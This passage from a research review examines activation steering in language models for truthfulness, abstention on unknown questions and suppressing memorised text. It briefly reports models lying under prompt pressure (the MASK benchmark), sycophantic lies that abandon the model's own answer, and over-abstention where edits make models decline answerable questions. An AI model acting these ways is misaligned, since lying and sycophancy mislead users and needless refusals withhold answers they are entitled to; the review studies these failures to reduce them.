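The table gives their results for different directions in LLaMA-7B, each at its best steering strength. The joint score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

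| Direction | Strength | True (%) | Joint score (%) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31.6 | 30.5 | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3 | 31.2 | 2.19 |
| Probe's own direction | 15 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 2.21 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 45.1 | 42.3 | 2.41 |

About 94% of the steered answers were informative, compared with 97% before steering (the joint score divided by the truth score). So the model did not get its higher score by declining to answer. At greater steering strengths it outputs "I have no comment" more often, and the joint score falls again. The rise in loss from 2.16 to 2.41 means that perplexity on ordinary text went up by 28%, from about 8.7 to 11.1.

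The random direction barely changed the score, which is evidence that the choice of direction matters. But it also barely disturbed the model, so we still don't know what a random edit would do if it were as disruptive as the chosen one. The choice of heads mattered too. When Li and colleagues edited all the heads, the best joint score was 35.4.

In a separate comparison where each method could use 5% of the questions, steering reached a joint score of 43.5, lower than the 49.5 reached by putting example questions and answers in the prompt. Doing both gave 51.4, about two points more than prompting alone. Steering produced larger gains in models with instruction training. Alpaca's joint score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5 to 74.0. But Vicuna's perplexity doubled, and its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

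### Steering towards honesty

Zou and colleagues built their honesty vectors without labelled true and false answers. They took general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA and ran each one twice, once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The resulting reading vector is the same for every input.

Their contrast vector is specific to each question. The model processes the question under both instructions, and the method adds the difference between the two hidden states to the hidden states of the ordinary run. Editing one layer changes what later layers compute, so the difference has to be recalculated at each target layer in turn. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

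To avoid that cost, they trained a low-rank adapter, a set of small matrices attached to the attention weights. For each training example they computed

target = original hidden state + α × contrast vector

and adjusted the matrices until the adapted model's hidden states came close to the target on the tokens of the response. The adapter can then be merged into the weights. Strictly speaking, this is retraining, with a steering vector supplying the target.

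The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-Chat on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where one option is correct.

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Low-rank adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The fixed vector raised the score by 3 to 7 points, and the contrast vector raised it by 17 to 18. Zou and colleagues report that telling the models to be truthful did not raise the score. Editing the models' internal representations with the difference that this instruction makes was therefore more useful than giving the instruction in a prompt.

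They also scored the options by their readings on a truthfulness direction, without steering the model. Accuracy for the 70B model rose from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%, and they concluded that the model was often giving answers it internally represented as false. But asking the same model to rate how truthful each answer was gave an accuracy of 59.2%. This closes almost three-quarters of the gap without access to hidden states, which fits the argument that much "hidden" knowledge is available in the output.

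The odd-one-out shortcut in this version of the benchmark probably doesn't explain these gains. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that such rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. But these rules compare the options with each other, whereas Zou and colleagues scored each option by its own probability.

### Errors despite knowledge

TruthfulQA mixes questions a model could answer with questions it could not. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* keeps only trivia questions that Llama-2-7B answers correctly in at least four of five attempts. Three false examples are then added at the start of the prompt, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H, and these cause the model to get some of the questions wrong. The test set has equal numbers of questions the model now gets wrong and questions it still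 gets right, so the model scores about 50% without steering.

| Edit | Correct answers written | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 8.4 |
| Attention output, fixed layers | 57.0% | 8.3 |
| Hidden state, fixed layers | 13.9% | 86.1 |
| Hidden state, gated | 62.2% | 8.5 |

Editing the hidden state in the same layers for every question badly damaged the model. The gated version edits only layers where a detector is accurate and flags the question as a likely error. It gave the best result and did almost no damage. Its net gain on Llama-2-7B was about 13 points, equal to a quarter of the errors. Most of the model's errors on facts it knew therefore remained, even in a test set built to suit steering. The gain was about 24 points on Goat-7B, a further-trained version of Llama-2-7B.

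A second test supplies a passage that contradicts the model's memory and counts ignoring the passage as an error. The ungated edit to the hidden state made the model rank the passage's answer above the remembered one 81% of the time, up from 50%. But the model wrote the passage's answer in only 0.5% of cases, and its perplexity rose to 2,465. This edit would have looked like the best one if only the ranking had been measured. Edits to attention outputs did much less damage, and in this test they raised the share of correct written answers from 8% to 23%.

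The results also depended on when the hidden states were recorded. Most earlier methods, including Inference-Time Intervention, build the vector from states recorded after the answer, although the edit has to work before the answer exists. Vectors built from states recorded before the answer were no better at changing the ranking, but they led to correct written answers more often and to lower perplexity.

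The wording of the trivia test's prompt weakens its conclusion. The prompt labels the false examples "wrong answer" and puts the same label before the space for the model's own answer. A model that gives a false answer there may be following the pattern correctly, so steering may partly be overriding an instruction. The study also excludes facts the model does not know, where the best the model could do is abstain, so it does not test whether steering fails on them.

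### One truth direction or several?

All of these methods assume that a direction estimated from some statements will work on others. *The Geometry of Truth*, a 2023 paper by Marks and Tegmark, found directions in Llama-2 that separated true statements from false ones across several datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain this and finds that wording predicts truth little better than chance on most of the datasets, so the directions must capture something more. But a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another correctly labelled only 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, and 55% in the 70B model. Because 7% is far below chance, the direction in the 13B model must have pointed almost exactly the wrong way for these statements.

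Negation can cause the same reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements confused true with false on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, then worked properly in the middle layers. They were nearly perfect on the original statements from layer 4, so a researcher who saw only the usual accuracy figures would have had no reason to avoid steering in layers 4 to 10.

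How well a direction transfers also depends on the task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer among three sets of factual questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but that directions for most other pairs of tasks are close to perpendicular. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, but were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. Models therefore seem to have both general and specific truth directions.

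### Do the gains persist in newer models?

Researchers continue to report gains on TruthfulQA, mostly in small open-weight models from 2024. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raises the joint score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% while keeping over 96% of answers informative. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into weight edits. For a similar loss of capability, these edits make Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B prefer true answers more often than rival methods do.

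Some of the evidence is weak. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports gains for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but it uses only 81 questions in total to build and test the vector. If half were used for testing, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Simple fixed vectors now look weak compared with trained edits. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. In LLaDA-8B, a fixed vector raised the joint score from 40.3 to 42.2, while a trained network that chose a new direction and strength in each round raised it to 51.3. The network's results, like the low-rank adapter's, come partly from training, in this case on factual answers.

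Other work studies honesty rather than truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. This comes closer to measuring whether a model will state what it knows, because a sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie. Zou and colleagues' low-rank adapter made Llama-2 models more honest on this test but did not eliminate lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spreads the edit over many layers, with the greatest strength in the middle of that range, and improved honesty in six of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

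*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the largest gains. Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers 53.6% of the time without steering and 75.5–81.2% with it, depending on the method. The improvement was greatest on known facts and on facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on questions about statistics, which were less like the examples used to build the steering vectors. These results show that steering can counteract pressure to lie, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces ordinary errors, which occur when nothing in the prompt encourages a false answer.

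Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and is well behind the best models of 2026. It is still unclear whether steering would help those models state more of what they know, particularly since they can already recover many facts by reasoning.

### Common myths or facts in general?

The TruthfulQA results may not show greater factual accuracy, even if they are all sound. The questions are about popular misconceptions, and the true answer is often that nothing happens or that the story is a myth, so an edit that made a model more inclined to contradict popular claims would score well. The informativeness rating wouldn't reveal this, because "No, cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" is both true and informative. Li and colleagues describe their target as avoiding common misconceptions and say that the benchmark doesn't cover the full meaning of truth.

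Without further tuning, the same edit also raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This suggests that the edit does more than make the model deny myths. But all three tests were multiple choice, and in the first two the model only had to rank the right answer above one plausible falsehood written by GPT-4, so the gains may not carry over to text the model generates.

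Ying and colleagues ran a more direct test on ordinary facts, using 1,024 SimpleQA questions and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. Directions specific to one domain raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general truth direction lowered it by 0.07. The domain-specific directions had their largest effect where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and almost none where it favoured the wrong one, so they seldom changed a wrong answer into a right one.

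## Can steering make a model admit that it does not know?

If a model lacks a fact, no edit to its hidden states will supply it, and the best the model can do is abstain. Steering can help it abstain only if its hidden states differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and if changing them affects whether it answers. Several models meet both conditions. The main difficulty is over-abstention, where an edit that makes a model decline more questions it can't answer also makes it decline questions it would have answered correctly.

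### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on one group and inactive on the other, and kept those that separated the groups for all four kinds of name. One of these features responds to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

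To see whether the features affect behaviour, they asked the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2-2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the direction of the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could output anything along it, the model declined far less often. Adding the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent an answer, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, that the model normally declined. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

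The effect comes partly from attention. Certain attention heads in later layers help recall facts about a name by reading from its last token, and they attend to that token more when the name is known. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. The edit therefore interferes with recall as well as making the model decline, which is a problem when the model knows the answer.

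Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from more interpretable features, traced how those features influence each other, and tested the results by changing features in the original model. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group, so the model declines to answer unless those features are active.

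For example, Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it had no record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

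The same mechanism may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it, so an edit that responds only to unfamiliar names would miss errors like this one.

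Lindsey and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They had to change the features by much more than their normal values to get interesting effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their examples are also cases where their method worked, and it gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

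### Do models normally use these features?

An edit can change behaviour by pushing a feature to values it never takes in practice. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the edit in the same Gemma model on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had found abstention closer to 100%, perhaps partly because they searched replies for set phrases, while Che and Li used an AI judge that they had checked against human labels.

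They then set the feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature at the same token to the far higher value that the original steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points.

In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value from one to the other. Without any edit, the model abstained about 28 points more often on the unknown names. Copying the value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced only 12% of this gap, again too little to rule out chance. The feature can therefore control abstention without being what the model normally relies on most.

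The known-name feature did no better. Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses a video game's common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it uses the rare abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs of common and rare names, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value had no effect.

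A difference-of-means direction captured more of the gap in abstention between known and unknown names, although the results depended on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving known names the value that unknown names have along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap, but the reverse edit removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the first edit reproduced 27% and the reverse removed 61%. So at least in Llama, a shift as large as the natural difference between known and unknown names is enough to make the model decline to answer. Making it decline is the easier half of the task, because a useful edit must also leave responses about known names unchanged.

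### CASAL: training a layer to reproduce the edit

In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use steering vectors to produce training targets. CASAL stands for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning. "Amortized" means that the method pays the cost of steering once, during training, so the finished model needs no edit while it runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, it works as follows:

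1. Sample ten answers to each question. Label the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
2. Record the hidden state h at the last token of each question, after layer 16. Subtract the average for known questions from the average for unknown ones to get the steering vector v.
3. Compute a target for each question, with a steering strength α of 4:

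   unknown question: target = h + αv

   known question: target = h − αv

4. Train part of the feed-forward block in layer 16 to bring the layer's output as close as possible to these targets, measured by squared distance. Then put the new weights back into the model.

The targets push the two groups in opposite directions. If the groups' averages start a distance d apart, the targets are (1 + 2α)d apart, which is nine times as far when α = 4. The layer receives no label at this point, so in effect it learns both a gate, which picks the direction from the incoming hidden state, and the edit itself.

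Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three ordinary fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies. To teach abstention this way, researchers usually keep the model's correct answers as examples and replace its wrong ones with "I don't know", as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse replies, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, after training on one group of questions and testing on another.

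| Method | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Known questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

Yang and colleagues call the first column the hallucination rate. They report that CASAL reduces it by about 30–40% across several benchmarks, but the individual reductions range from 18 percentage points on one test to 51 on this one. All four methods did about equally well on this test, so ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain without a steering vector.

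CASAL's clearest advantage is that it needs less data and computation. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. It also used about 30 times less computation per token than fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, because it trains part of one layer and doesn't have to run the others. This figure covers only the final training step and excludes sampling ten answers to every question and recording the hidden states, though the other methods need the sampled answers too.

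CASAL also seems to transfer better. After training on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia, the model attempted 32% of unknown questions based on other web pages, down from 51%. It declined 12% of the known ones, up from 8%, while the other methods declined 15–18%. On EntityQA, which uses the questions about players, films, cities and songs from Ferrando and colleagues, the same kind of training gave these results:

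| Method | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% |

The paper reports that CASAL lowered the first figure from 50.7%, but this starting point is doubtful. The paper gives the same 50.7% for the TriviaQA web questions. It also gives the same starting accuracy, 95.8%, for both datasets, although another of its tables gives 88.6% for EntityQA. The comparison between the four trained models does not depend on the starting point.

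Over-abstention did appear in one test with images. A vision-language model trained with CASAL attempted 33% of unknown questions about dishes from around the world, down from 72%, but it also declined 25% of known questions, up from 14%. On a similar test with landmarks, abstention on known questions did not rise.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a steering vector while the model runs. This reduced how often the model tried to answer unknown questions by about as much as CASAL did, but applying it at layer 30 cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10%. Layer 30 is an unfavourable place to compare the two methods, since both worked best in layers 10 to 20.

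### What counts as a hallucination in these tests

CASAL's hallucination rate is the share of replies to unknown questions that contain no abstention phrase, whether or not those replies are false. A question counts as unknown even if the model answers it correctly three times in ten, so some of the "hallucinations" may be correct answers.

A phrase check can also miss false claims, because a reply can admit ignorance and then make something up. In one sample reply, the trained model wrote that it couldn't find much information about the song "I Wanna Be a Hippy", then credited a song of that name to Technotronic. The song is by Technohead.

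The figures for known questions have a similar problem. Before training, 91.1% of the replies to known PopQA questions counted as correct and 18.2% as declined. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of the replies must have counted as both. The list of phrases includes "difficult to" and "do not have", which can easily appear in a correct answer.

This may explain why, on PopQA, CASAL lowered accuracy on known questions by about 7 points but raised the share of declined questions by only 1 point. Some replies that used to hedge and then give the right answer may now only hedge. These would have counted as declined both before and after steering, so the refusal rate would not change even though the user had lost an answer. The refusal rate could therefore understate over-abstention.

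### Persona vectors and preventative steering

The methods so far depend on whether the model knows the answer to a particular question. Persona vectors instead represent hallucination as a general trait, like a tendency to flatter the user. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a trait's vector automatically from a written description of the trait, then choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait.

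Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's tendency to hallucinate, even when the training data is true. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, argues that new facts and fabrications are similar for a model, because neither matches what it learned before. Training it to state new facts may therefore make it more likely to state things it is uncertain about.

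Preventative steering tries to stop this by adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a reading of 5 along the hallucination direction, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training would change the weights until the reading reached 5. If the added vector supplies the extra 3 throughout training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the reading returns to 2 when the vector is removed.

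The post tests this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 facts about events after the model's training data ended, each included in 20 differently worded conversations. To measure hallucination, the researchers sampled ten replies to each of 20 separate questions and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 20 and answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this accuracy to 93% but also increased hallucination.

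Both kinds of steering could bring the hallucination score back to about 20. Subtracting the vector after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score. With preventative steering, accuracy on the new facts was 79%, a loss of 14 points, and the MMLU score hardly changed. The accuracy measure counts wrong answers and abstentions alike, so it doesn't show whether the model lost those 14 points by answering wrongly or by abstaining.

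The researchers also applied preventative steering while training on ordinary medical data, which doesn't increase hallucination. The hallucination score fell from its usual level to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. The model may have become better at telling what it knows, but a model that declined every question would presumably get a very low score too. The post does not report how often the model declined questions it could have answered, and MMLU is a poor substitute for that measure because it is multiple choice.

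### Better self-knowledge or more refusals?

Suppose a model internally scores each question by how answerable it seems, and answers if the score is above some threshold. Steering could reduce its false answers by raising the threshold, but the model would then also decline some questions it would have got right. Steering could instead improve the scores, so that the model declines more of the questions it can't answer while still answering the ones it can. Only the second change improves the model's self-knowledge. To tell the two apart, a study needs results for both questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

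Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured something close to this score. They took the output score of the most probable first token of an answer and subtracted that of the most probable first token of an admission of ignorance. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or admitted ignorance 97.6% of the time. Their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

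Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, typically about 5% of the total. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times. They also trained a small separate network to determine from the components' contributions whether the model should abstain.

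| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Amplify abstention components | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| Amplify answering components | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| Separate trained network | about 25% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

The overall figures for the two kinds of amplification are simple averages of the results for answerable and unanswerable questions. The 25% follows from the trained network's other two results if there are equal numbers of each type of question.

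Amplifying the abstention components reduced false answers by a third, but the total number of mistakes barely changed because the model also declined more questions it should have answered. The edit had much the same effect as raising the threshold for answering. The trained network reduced both kinds of error, so the components do contain information that the model does not use. The network also improved on the model's own decisions in all 24 tests on two new sets of questions, including tests with two larger models. However, it decides whether to answer without changing any hidden states, so it does not steer the model.

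Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, saw the same trade-off with steering vectors. They built a contrast set from pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as who wrote "Pride and Prejudice" and who wrote "Starlight Reverie", an invented novel. Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often on both invented and real names. Random vectors had no effect, so disruption alone can't explain the result.

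They also built directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, and found that steering along any one of the three directions affected the other kinds of abstention. Subtracting one of these directions to reduce over-abstention could therefore also weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests.

A higher threshold can still be worthwhile if the two kinds of question are far enough apart. Galeone and colleagues, whose difference-of-means direction made Gemma 2-2B fabricate more, got better results with a direction tied more closely to the model's output. They built one direction from words that tend to open a refusal, such as "cannot", then took a second direction, which detects invented names, and rotated it 15 degrees towards the first. With the rotated direction, the model declined 60% of questions about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%. It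 wrongly declined one of the 55 real questions (1.8%), which included 20 on uncommon facts, such as the capital of Nauru, and 10 with names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. With so few real questions, the true rate of wrong refusals could be several times higher.

CASAL has the strongest evidence of improving the scores themselves. On PopQA, it cut attempts at unknown questions by 51 points and increased refusals of known questions by only 1 point. Raising a threshold would be unlikely to achieve this. Even allowing for the 7-point loss of accuracy, the model separated known from unknown questions much better than before.

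It is less clear that the model did this by using its own knowledge. Among the PopQA questions that Yang and colleagues labelled, Llama-3.1-8B knew the answers to 82% of those about a country's or region's capital but only 6% of those about a person's place of birth. A model that learned to decline questions about birthplaces would therefore appear better at recognising what it does not know. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about probes, and compares each one with a classifier given only the question's text. It adds that many test sets do not separate facts the model lacks from events after its training data ended, which a classifier might recognise from the question alone. The transfer from TriviaQA to EntityQA is better evidence for CASAL, because the questions take a different form, but a comparison with a text-only classifier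 would be more convincing.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to train for this balance directly. During training, *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model knows from groups of sampled answers and adjusts the rewards for answering and abstaining accordingly. Training has two stages because a model rewarded for abstaining too early can fall into an "abstention trap". The first stage explores what the model can answer, and the second trains it to abstain on questions it still gets wrong. The paper reports fewer hallucinations with accuracy still high, including on types of questions absent from the training data.

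## Does a "memorisation direction" exist, or does any disturbance stop recitation?

A fall in recitation alone doesn't show that an edit acted on memory, because garbled output also counts as "not memorised". To show that a "memorisation direction" exists, researchers need to find a direction that reduces recitation more than other directions that damage the model's ordinary writing equally. Zou and colleagues report a direction that seems to do this. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, steered with randomly chosen features and concluded that any perturbation would reduce recitation.

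### Subtracting a direction for famous text

Zou and colleagues built two contrast sets. The first compares well-known quotations with quotations written by GPT-4. The second compares the opening lines of famous books, plays and poems with openings that GPT-4 wrote in a similar style. They extracted a direction from each set as they did for their other reading vectors, but added no instructions to the text, because a famous passage should trigger recall by itself. Each direction accurately separated famous from synthetic text, even on the kind of text used to build the other direction.

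They then gave LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, the openings of more than 100 well-known quotations that they had not used to build the vectors. As a control, they shuffled each vector's entries, which keeps its length but changes its direction.

| Edit | Exact completions | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 96.8 |
| Quotation vector, shuffled | 85.4% | 92.9 |
| Quotation vector, added | 81.6% | 91.7 |
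| Quotation vector, subtracted | 47.6% | 69.9 |
| Literature vector, shuffled | 87.4% | 94.6 |
| Literature vector, added | 84.5% | 91.2 |
| Literature vector, subtracted | 37.9% | 69.8 |

The percentages are all consistent with a set of 103 quotations, of which the model completed 92 without steering, 49 with the quotation vector subtracted and 39 with the literature vector subtracted. The gaps in completion rate between the subtracted and shuffled vectors are 38 and 50 percentage points, far too large to be chance.

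Adding the vector is a stricter control than shuffling it, because the edit has the same length and lies along the same axis. If the model were simply fragile along that axis, adding the vector should do about as much harm as subtracting it, but adding it lowered the scores by only 8 and 5 points. This is good evidence for a memorisation direction, though not conclusive, because a famous quotation presumably has a high reading along the axis already. Adding the vector may therefore leave the model able to recite, while subtracting it may push the hidden state to a point where the model can't write normally.

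If exact completions score 100 for similarity, the others must average about 43 with the quotation vector subtracted and 51 with the literature vector subtracted. The model could get scores like these by writing either sensible new endings or nonsense instead of reciting. Zou and colleagues don't report a measure of fluency for this experiment, the layers they steered or the steering strength.

### Steering with random features

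Suri and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 model, for the first few lines of 40 well-known books under 100 random settings. Each setting combined a layer (9, 20 or 31), one of about 131,000 sparse autoencoder features at that layer, and a strength between −100 and 100. Under the formula printed in the paper, a strength of 50 adds fifty times the feature's largest observed activation, which is a very large edit.

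Recall, measured by the longest common subsequence, fell markedly only when the intervention's strength exceeded 50 in either direction. This happened at all three layers, and no feature stood out.

The edits also damaged the model. Suri and colleagues had it paraphrase 50 sentences from news articles and scored the paraphrases with BERTScore, which compares meaning, and METEOR, which compares wording but allows synonyms. They measured perplexity with GPT-2.

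| Layer steered | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity relative to no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1 |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.17 |

Perplexity averaged 1.9 times the unsteered level. All these averages include weak edits that barely affected recall, so edits strong enough to suppress it probably did more damage than average. Scores on reasoning tasks stayed close to normal when the edit was at layer 31, but strong edits at layer 9 often left the model unable to follow instructions. The recall test requires the model to follow an instruction, so some of the apparent memory loss may be a failure to follow it.

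When Suri and colleagues asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "successful" edits produced very different outputs. Steering with a feature for San Francisco at a strength of 50 produced a fluent, invented line about a chilly morning in that city. A feature for distressing situations, at 84, made the model repeat words such as "things" and "pains". A feature for cats, at 75, led to remarks about the word "meow". Suri and colleagues compare strong steering to regularisation, a training technique that discourages a model from overfitting its examples, and suggest that steering makes the model rely on general patterns instead of recall. These samples suggest that steering more often makes the model write about something else.

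Their failure to find a special feature is weak evidence that none exists, because they sampled only 100 of about 393,000 features across the three layers. If one feature in 1,000 acted specifically on recitation, a sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

### How both results can be true

Suppose that a random edit hardly affects recitation until it is large enough to overwhelm the model, while an edit in the right direction reduces recitation at a much smaller size. Small edits would then work only in the right direction, while large edits would work in almost any direction. Zou and colleagues' shuffled vectors reduced recitation by 2 to 4 points, so their edit was probably small in this sense, and Suri and colleagues' strongest edits were well into the large range.

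*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern from steering an OLMo model towards or away from story events labelled "social". A random direction lowered the share of these events by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 points at 32. The learned direction raised the share by 24 and 34 points relative to the random one, and lowered it by 18 and 25 points when reversed. So a random vector can have a real effect, while a learned one has a larger and more specific effect. However, the comparison used only one random direction.

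*Many Are My Names* (2026) tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them changed the text consistently enough to pass a screening test. Of these effects, 69–85% were indistinct, compared with 21–26% for selected sparse autoencoder features. Suri and colleagues' "random" edits used unselected sparse autoencoder features, and several of them imposed a recognisable topic or style. These edits may therefore divert a model from a famous passage more readily than Zou and colleagues' shuffled vectors would.

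The direction can also matter less when the steering strength varies with the input. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), a method that adjusts the strength to the context worked about as well with random directions as with learned ones on six of 11 tasks. When the method was applied to maths problems, however, random directions did more damage to the model's other abilities. A memorisation edit whose strength changes from token to token therefore needs to be compared with an edit in a random direction whose strength varies in the same way.

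An edit that harms recitation more than other abilities may not be acting on memory, because recitation could be more fragile. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added random noise, about 10–50% as large as a typical hidden state, to first-layer hidden states in models from six families. In every family, more noise shifted memorisation scores further. Later layers partly removed the disturbance, but less well for memorised sequences than for others. Random noise can therefore harm recitation more than other abilities without targeting a particular direction.

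Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found nearly the opposite when they disturbed the prompt. In GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, they replaced one token at a time in a 50-token prefix with a random token. On average, memorised continuations changed less than non-memorised ones. The results may differ because a prompt with one odd word is still an ordinary kind of input, while noise creates hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

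Some passages were exceptions. In one, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, reduced the matching text from 50 tokens to 5. The new continuations were mostly grammatical and sensible. So a disturbance can stop recitation by leading the model to write a different but still fluent continuation, and low perplexity alone doesn't prove that an edit removed a memory.

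Stoehr and colleagues also found evidence that recitation depends on particular parts of a model. They retrained only the 0.1% of weights most involved in memorised passages, which suppressed recitation and changed other text less than retraining all the weights did. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work. Although this result is about weights, it makes it more plausible that some directions in the hidden states matter more than others for recitation.

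### What does "famous versus synthetic" contrast?

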